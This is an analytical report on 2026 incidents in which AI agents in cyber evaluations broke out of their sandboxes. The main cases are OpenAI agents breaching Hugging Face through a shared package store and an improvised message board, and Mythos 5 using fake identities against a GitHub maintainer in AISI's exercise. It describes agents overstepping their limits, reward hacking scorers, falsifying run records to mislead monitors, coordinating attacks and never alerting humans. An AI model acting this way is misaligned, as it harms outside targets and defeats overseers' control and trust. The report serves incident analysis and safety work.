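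Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's greater hacking skill may explain part of this gap. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often than the other two. Some of these, such as creating a fake identity, take less skill than completing the whole attack, so Astra was probably also more likely to try.

The starting point also matters, because an agent that has just read about a series of failures has more reason to look for another route than one starting fresh. The 29.2% is therefore the rate for an agent in a tempting position with its cyber classifiers off. It does not measure how often Astra would attack outside software during ordinary security work.

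AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of components inside the local environment. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better because a person can refuse, but it offers no protection when nobody is there to answer.

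AISI sees the main limitation as the possibility that the models noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model might take more liberties when nothing seems real, or behave better when it suspects a test. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. In AISI's earlier exercise on the live internet, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This shows that agents sometimes behave this way towards real targets, but Astra's rate against them is unknown.

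According to OpenAI, Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol did in the company's own alignment tests. This is compatible with AISI's result, since a model can break fewer rules across a broad set of situations but more in one that AISI chose because agents had misbehaved there before. A propensity rate means little without a description of the situation in which it was measured. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

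AISI considers past incidents a valuable source of such tests, but tests built from them can only detect known kinds of failure. Likewise, before its own incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, though Anthropic has since added one.

### Rewarding the wrong route

OpenAI's search of its training records after the Hugging Face breach also pointed to reinforcement learning as the source of much of the models' behaviour. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a model can earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Training then reinforces this behaviour just as it would an honest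 solution.

OpenAI gives two examples from training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy, and submitted that copy as its answer. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set the time. It found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. Both agents received a positive reward.

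OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the breach. Most of it was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that finding a shortcut can be what a user wants, which makes it hard to decide what training should penalise. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

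These findings fit the explanation that training taught the models to leave the task. They are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because OpenAI does not describe a comparison model that went through the same training without the flawed tasks. Anthropic investigated whether training had caused a different fault, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found examples in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it found no single root cause. More training aimed at good conduct did reduce the fault.

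OpenAI describes its agents as looking for solutions to steal from Hugging Face. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Both aims count as reward hacking, but the second is more worrying for testers because an agent that can fool the scorer can make any result look genuine.

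### Persistence and unsolvable tasks

OpenAI had trained the internal model behind the breach to be highly persistent. Its agents rarely gave up on a task, and over time they often turned to prohibited methods. An agent's chance of joining the unsanctioned message board, which agents used to trade information, could rise with the amount of reasoning it did.

Some increase is expected because longer runs give an agent more opportunities to leave the task. If an agent had a 1% chance of leaving the task in each hour, it would do so in about 10% of ten-hour runs and 39% of fifty-hour runs, without becoming any more inclined to misbehave. OpenAI reports that agents turned to other methods after honest ones failed, which suggests that the hourly chance also rises. In either case, the propensity measured in short tests will understate the risk in long runs.

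The clearest evidence concerns impossible tasks. Across many attempts at OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the agents discussed D tasks in all, the share of unsolved tasks that came up was 0.93D/198, and the share of solved tasks was 0.07D/700. D cancels when one divides the first by the second:

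(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, or 2%.

Some of the 198 never-solved tasks may have a solution that no model has found, so the ratio may reflect difficulty as well as impossibility. It also compares tasks, not agents, and an agent that solves its task quickly has little reason to seek help. Still, a ratio this large makes it hard to believe that the agents would have formed anything like the same message board if OpenAI had removed those tasks.

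An impossible task often did not lead to misconduct. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used the board. If there were at least 20,000 agents, spread evenly over the tasks, then at least 4,400 had an unsolved one. Even if every agent that used the board came from that group, nearly three-quarters of the group did not use it. Some of these agents may have stopped early or never found the board, so this is not a measure of restraint.

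Testers can check their tasks more carefully before a run and give the agent an acceptable way to report that a task cannot be done. This would remove a common trigger for leaving the task in tests, but not in ordinary work, where files often go missing and tools often break. At the scale of its training runs, OpenAI found it hard to guarantee that every problem could be solved in the intended way.

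### What production instructions change

The models in the breach had lightweight, generic instructions. The instructions in OpenAI's products are fuller and encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and instructions could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another.

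This is encouraging, because a developer can change the instructions without retraining the model. It also suggests that the breach is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT users would see such behaviour. But OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result does not show which of them made the difference. The size of the typical drop is also unclear, because the claim is only that the rate "can drop" by that much. And since the model itself is unchanged, somebody who runs it with other instructions may lose the benefit.

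A hundredfold reduction can still leave a problem when many agents are running. If it applied proportionally to the 1,200 agents on the message board, 12 would remain, and it took only one agent to set the board up. The drop might be larger, since a board with few visitors would have attracted less collaboration. OpenAI's figure measures individual runs, so it doesn't show how a group would behave.

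Instructions may also become less effective during a long run. To test this, Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. These replays started near points where the model was already misbehaving, so an instruction given at the start might work better. Still, a test that covers only the beginning of a run could make an instruction look more reliable than it is.

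### Misaligned, badly instructed or mistaken?

People have explained these violations in several ways, and each explanation implies a different remedy. If the instructions were at fault, testers should write better ones. If the agents mistook real systems for simulated ones, testers should make the difference clear. If the models were misaligned (disposed to act in ways their developers did not want), developers need to change the training.

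Bad instructions explain some cases well. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents were wrong about internet access and never stated which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carelessly assumed it was in scope, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the agent could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

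Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks in AISI's live exercise "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the classifiers. His criticism of the test design is fair, but the design cannot explain why one model took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed one of the exercise's attacks from a fixed point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models under similar conditions.

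Unclear limits also do not explain the conduct of OpenAI's agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their task. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, which implies that they at least expected it to reject their method.

In July, Anthropic favoured the explanation that its models had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation, because they had repeatedly written this in their chain of thought. It withdrew that claim in September after testing it on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model pieces of evidence from the PyPI run, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its actions. The model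 could recognise the evidence, but during the task it explained it away or ignored it.

Anthropic also changed what the model saw just before it committed to the upload. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting this way because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet made the model abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

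AISI reached a similar conclusion about the GitHub attack in October. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, and the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 sometimes wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated but never made the opposite mistake, a pattern AISI calls motivated reasoning. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in both directions.

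Plain information largely stopped the model in Anthropic's experiments, which used an explicit statement, but not in AISI's, which used an edited summary. The incidents also differed, and only Anthropic put the information directly in the output the model was about to act on. Reminders have less effect as they get older, which may account for some of the difference.

Misalignment best explains the behaviour of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents, provided the word does not imply a secret plan. In Mythos 5, Anthropic found reckless persistence and biased reasoning, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive automated graders, again in pursuit of a score. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned, but stresses the unusual combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. Those conditions help explain when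 the agents left the task, but not why agents that recognised the limits went past them.

Simulations may not be able to show whether training has fixed this. When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated.

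## The Hugging Face breach and the warnings that preceded it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. Sixty days earlier, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had left other agents a message in the internal package store that supplied their software. In late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, staff noticed parts of what followed, but the evaluations continued or soon resumed.

Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report and a shorter account it published the same day, 26 August. METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier events in training, OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

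The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date (2026) | Days from breach | What was visible | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | 60–59 before | Agents leave each other notes in the package store | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| About 26 May | 46 before | Agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI reports no decision |
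| 27 June | 14 before | Alert about a port sweep; agents are misusing the store | On-call responders | The run need not stop |
| 5 July | 6 before | Outage; agents have administrator control of the store | Incident responders | Rebuild the store and revoke logins |
| 7 July | 4 before | The rebuilt store is running | OpenAI | Resume cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | 0–2 after | Agents move through Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Cut off their access |
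| 16 July | 5 after | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, including OpenAI | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | 8 after | Alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI's responders | Stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | 9 after | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies | Treat the two cases as one |
| 21 July | 10 after | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | – |

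### Notes between agents, and a way online

The earliest known trace dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file of its own to the store. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents, but its sandbox had no internet access. It tried to make the store fetch the documents and failed. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have a copy, and left a note in the store asking for one.

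On 13 May other agents probing the store found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, which let them write files, so they did not have to break anything. That day an agent with limited web access also searched for the missing database using a stranger's Hugging Face token, a kind of password, which someone had exposed online. Agents were thus already responding to blocked tasks by contacting each other and using other people's credentials two months before the breach.

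OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing at the time. A suitable rule would simply have barred agents that were meant to work alone from writing anything other agents could read. If the store had to accept files, a program could have flagged everything that wasn't a software package, without reading any agent's reasoning. By July it would have flagged many entries. Wijk and colleagues examined the part of the store that held the main message board, and estimated from a sample that under 5% of its nearly 19 million other entries looked like ordinary use.

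By 26 May, agents could use the store as a relay to the internet. On the same day, agents with limited web access in a separate workload used six exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay program there. OpenAI has found no link between that workload and the breach. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

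A better rule would have treated internet access from a closed sandbox as an incident in itself. The team would have had to stop the run, hand the case to a named person and warn everyone else whose agents used the store. Reporting the exposed tokens to Hugging Face might also have prompted a search for others, weeks before agents found a larger set.

### The run that need not stop

By 17 June the agents were holding two-way conversations on a second copy of the store. On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the store, and within 25 minutes they had created two administrator accounts.

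The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan that checks which services on a network respond. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to leave messages for each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible reason is that scanning looks normal in an exercise where agents are told to hack, so a responder who learns about the exercise may consider the alert explained. But the exercise doesn't explain the message board shared with agents in other sandboxes, which the responders had already found, because no ExploitGym task called for one.

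A better rule would have required the responders to stop the run unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the new rule would have led to a pause if somebody had classed the alert as severe. A pause would have given the responders time to inspect the store, where a list of administrators would presumably have shown the two new accounts. Instead, the agents kept their control for nine days and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the store's server.

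### Rebuilding the store and starting again

People returned to the problem only after the agents sent so much traffic through the store that it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI mentions no other alert between 27 June and the outage, so agents that sent less traffic might have kept control for longer.

On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user, the add-ons and settings that had been changed, and concluded that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked use of the flaw the agents had exploited and reported it to the store's maker. As a repair of a compromised server, the response was quick and competent.

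On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of the response either did not know about it or did not understand its significance. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. OpenAI had fixed the flaw without establishing why its agents had exploited it or whether they would look for another. At midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI lists these attempts in its timeline but doesn't report that anyone noticed them at the time.

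Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The first runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC, and OpenAI's log shows agents reaching an outside website at 00:06 the next day. By that afternoon, the agents had a new message board that they could write to without logging in. The model that drove the breach had trained while the earlier board existed, so clearing the store did not remove what the model had learned from it.

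Before restarting, OpenAI should have had to show that the repaired environment could contain the same model. A small trial might not have been enough, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, a trial with 100 agents would reveal the problem about 1% of the time, but there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents escaped, and it could then tell the others. Ordering a smaller number of agents to try to escape would be more informative, and is close to the continuous testing OpenAI now plans.

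### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them through the package store. The blocked attempt should have raised an alert, because the test machine had no permission to go online, but OpenAI does not report that it did. On the same day, agents took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left online without a login, and used it as a base for later attacks.

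On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers leak secrets, and that afternoon agents ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

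The agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI reports no internal alert that revealed the attack while it was under way.

### How OpenAI learned of its own role

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Nobody yet suspected that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. A developer that runs thousands of hacking agents should have to search its own network records whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified agents. Such a search would probably have found something, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or realised whose it was.

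Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI itself. On 13 July they had stolen a key that let them create administrator logins for the rebuilt store. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left over from that theft and used it to regain control. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the systems that manage accounts and permissions at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator control over a research cluster.

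This alert concerned an attack on OpenAI that the company says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found its credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role a day later.

Responders needed about a day to make the connection once they treated the activity as an incident. The delays before the shutdown were longer, at 54 days from the internal team's observation and 22 days from the port-sweep alert.

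### What METR and Redwood Research examined

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had put the data together and what was missing. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

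They addressed seven agreed questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July, though almost every record they read dated from 7 July or later. They worked from a copy of the main message board and the records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the full chain of thought. To check that the records were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the records for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the records covered the agents behind more than 95% of the board's activity, although many records had small gaps.

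Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read in six days, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart and reporting differences between two datasets that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no lies. Their totals are probably sound, because the board survives, but their accounts of what agents were thinking are less certain.

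Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent became a coordinator and at times sent around a tenth of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results could help the others.

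The attack spread through the board in the same way. About 20% of the agents on it were involved before one of them confirmed that files could be taken from Hugging Face's servers, and participation then rose above 90%. The risk posed by one agent therefore depends on what the others have found, so a monitor that judges each run separately could miss hundreds of agents turning to the same target.

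A few agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack unethical. Others hesitated but were persuaded. One paused because Hugging Face lay outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of the task or that they had no way to do it. Giving agents an obvious way to report misconduct would be easy, but the behaviour of these 1,200 agents suggests that few would have used it without being trained to.

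### Why the agents attacked

The day after making the connection, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". But many of the agents already had what they needed to pass, which supports Wijk and colleagues' view that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer. Wijk and colleagues report in a summary that within four hours the board had a universal cheat, a way to work out the hidden flag for any task without exploiting the target.

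The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected OpenAI's scorer to include the paper's check for the intended flaw, so they didn't think the flag alone was enough. Many had impossible tasks, for which no honest record could pass that check. They hoped to find details of the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

The investigators had their analysis model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or the records of other runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The figures support their view that the scorer mattered more, but OpenAI's first account was incomplete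 rather than plainly wrong, since most of the agents were also interested in solutions or records.

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have submitted the flag on the first night and received full marks. The attack on Hugging Face therefore gained them nothing, and OpenAI would have learned little from their scores about why they did it.

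The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own runs to show one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records with faked steps, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the record. The agents discussed the deception openly in their chain of thought, so anyone monitoring it would have had unusually clear evidence, at least in this case.

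### Four failures behind the missed warnings

OpenAI had monitors on many of its large training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during these evaluations. Based on a replay of the records, OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to stop the attack. But people had already seen the message board 46 days before the breach, and again 14 days before. The same organisation would have had to interpret a monitor's alert, which would have helped only if it had led to a different decision.

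Staff also apparently handled the internal team's observation, the port sweep and the outage separately, without connecting them. Combining even weak warnings can change a decision. Suppose that one evaluation in a hundred has a serious containment failure, and that each warning is five times as likely in such an evaluation as in a sound one. A single warning raises the probability of a failure from 1% to about 5%, which a busy responder might tolerate. Three independent warnings raise it to about 56%. The real warnings were not independent, since they all came from agents misusing the store. But they were also much less ambiguous than those in the example, because the responders on 27 June had confirmed what the agents were doing. A shared incident log that responders had to search before closing an alert would have shown the leaders on 5 July that the outage was at least the third sign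 of trouble in six weeks.

The shared package store connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The use of one login for many workloads presumably also made it harder to tell which agent had done what. Removing the shared login on 5 July did not separate the agents, because the rebuilt store still served all of them, accepted entries from them and could reach the internet. Giving each run its own read-only copy of the software it needed would have removed the agents' connection to each other and their main route to the internet. This would have needed more storage and been less convenient for OpenAI, but it would have worked even if nobody had read the alerts.

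Finally, nobody was clearly responsible for the problem. A security team may see an agent scanning a network during a hacking test as a normal part of the test, and an alignment researcher may see agents leaving each other notes as an interesting habit rather than an intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that the behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the breach. It is now defining which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve its restart. If one person had held that authority in May, the internal team would have known whom to tell. This was probably the most important of the four failures, because staff who noticed the behaviour had no clear way to get it stopped.

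### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier because it arose from a rare combination of conditions. That fairly describes how agents came to attack another company, which OpenAI had not seen before on this scale. It is a less convincing reason for surprise, because agents with blocked tasks had been leaving each other messages since 12 May and had used strangers' Hugging Face tokens on 13 May. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, although the researchers may have learned this only in hindsight.

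The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter account published the same day it wrote "should have". "Should have" fits the evidence better, because on 27 June the responders had enough information to justify a pause and could see at the time that agents had built a channel nobody intended.

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, drew immediate criticism. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. The statement stressed how capable the models were and did not mention the message boards, the alert of 27 June or the compromise of 5 July. It credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. This was true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but by the time the team linked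 OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it. In OpenAI's defence, it published the statement one day after making that link and called its findings preliminary. Waiting for a full account would have left other companies uninformed for weeks.

Others wanted more detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions at a media event on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

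OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after the first disclosure. The report is unusually detailed, with a log timed to the minute and several facts that reflect badly on the company, so the critics got much of what they had asked for. However, the log covers the agents in detail but contains little about the staff who were supposed to oversee them.

A 28 July update to the first disclosure stated that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report is consistent with this but adds that the model behind part of the 19 July attack on OpenAI belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next release. OpenAI stresses that this was a distinct model with different later training. Even so, a reader of the July update could have concluded that the problem involved only an abandoned prototype and an existing product.

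Critics also questioned how independent the outside investigation was. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for outside scrutiny. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. OpenAI did set the dates under review and could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

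OpenAI's control over the scope kept the investigators from examining who had missed the warnings. That matters more than any influence over the findings, which do not read as though OpenAI had softened them. METR had called for a broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its proposal to trace misconduct to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one the world will get.

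### What the reports leave unexplained

The largest gap in OpenAI's account concerns what its staff did and why. The company has not explained what the internal team did after its observation in late May, why the on-call staff let the run continue, or why their discovery of the message board did not reach the leaders who handled the outage. It also hasn't said who approved the restart on 7 July or what evidence they had that it was safe. OpenAI says it is still reviewing these processes. Without these answers, outsiders can't tell whether staff broke a rule, followed a bad one or had none.

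The two reports also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the command record affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked steps in the records OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a separate log, but neither report explains the discrepancy. It matters because a monitor that relies on an agent's recorded actions is unreliable if the agent can falsify the log it reads.

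Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs but do not know what it was. Someone at OpenAI may have noticed a problem and stopped them deliberately, a week before the official alert, or a routine failure may have limited the damage to Hugging Face by chance.

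Less is known about the following week because the outside investigation covered events only through 13 July. The investigators did see signs that a later group of agents had rediscovered the board and resumed using it. OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, and by then agents had enough access that they might have been able to alter it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents did so but could not rule it out.

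## How other boundary violations came to light

Hugging Face detected and announced the attack on its systems. In most of the other cases that became public in 2026, the targets either noticed nothing or stopped the attack without learning where it came from. Developers and testers had to find the violations, which took from a few days to more than six months.

| Case | When agents acted (2026) | How it came to light | Time until discovery | Made public |
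|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | 25–28 July | Security alert about outgoing traffic | Up to 3 days | 4 August |
| Three organisations entered by Claude models | April at the earliest | Anthropic's search of old records | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 30 July |
| A fourth intrusion by a Claude model | January | Records that Anthropic's first search had missed | 26–36 weeks | 9 September |
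| A website entered by an OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | No date published | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown | 4 August |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI discovered it | At most 10 days | Late September |

### The alert at AISI

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. The instructions did not explain what the agents could do with the internet connection AISI had given them.

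On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the exercise began reading the agent's record. It found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

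That hour is how long AISI took to respond once it noticed. Agents had been acting outside the range since 25 July. The alert also depended on the agent's choice to use Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If an ordinary connection had worked, the traffic would have looked much like the internet use AISI allowed, and AISI might have missed it because it had only general security monitoring on the exercise.

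Someone outside AISI probably noticed first. The agent had invented several identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It could only have done this during its run, so the public challenge came before the run ended. But a maintainer who rejects suspicious code from a stranger can't know that the stranger is an agent in a government test, or whom to warn.

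Agents also sent people files and messages meant to make the recipients, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases because a person's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in ten runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, 95% Wilson interval 11–35%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run, out of 35 runs (3%, interval 0.5–15%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to this behaviour, a split of runs at least as uneven as nine and one would occur about 2% of the time.

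These calculations treat the runs as independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's run began in a similar way. OpenAI reports that the model reused a GitHub login token that another developer's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public view. The nine runs were therefore not nine separate decisions to leave the range, and the intervals understate the uncertainty. Anthropic's later replays of the GitHub attack are better evidence that Mythos 5 was more inclined to leave the range.

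In its other action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to expose a server on its test machine, loaded with exploit code, to the public internet. The attempt failed, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. AISI still counted the action, so its total of 19 includes actions that affected nobody.

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. About nine weeks after the alert, AISI could resume most of its evaluations, though it describes this as only the first phase.

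AISI now requires internet access to be justified for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That cannot fully explain why agents left the range, because some did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

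### What Anthropic found in its old records

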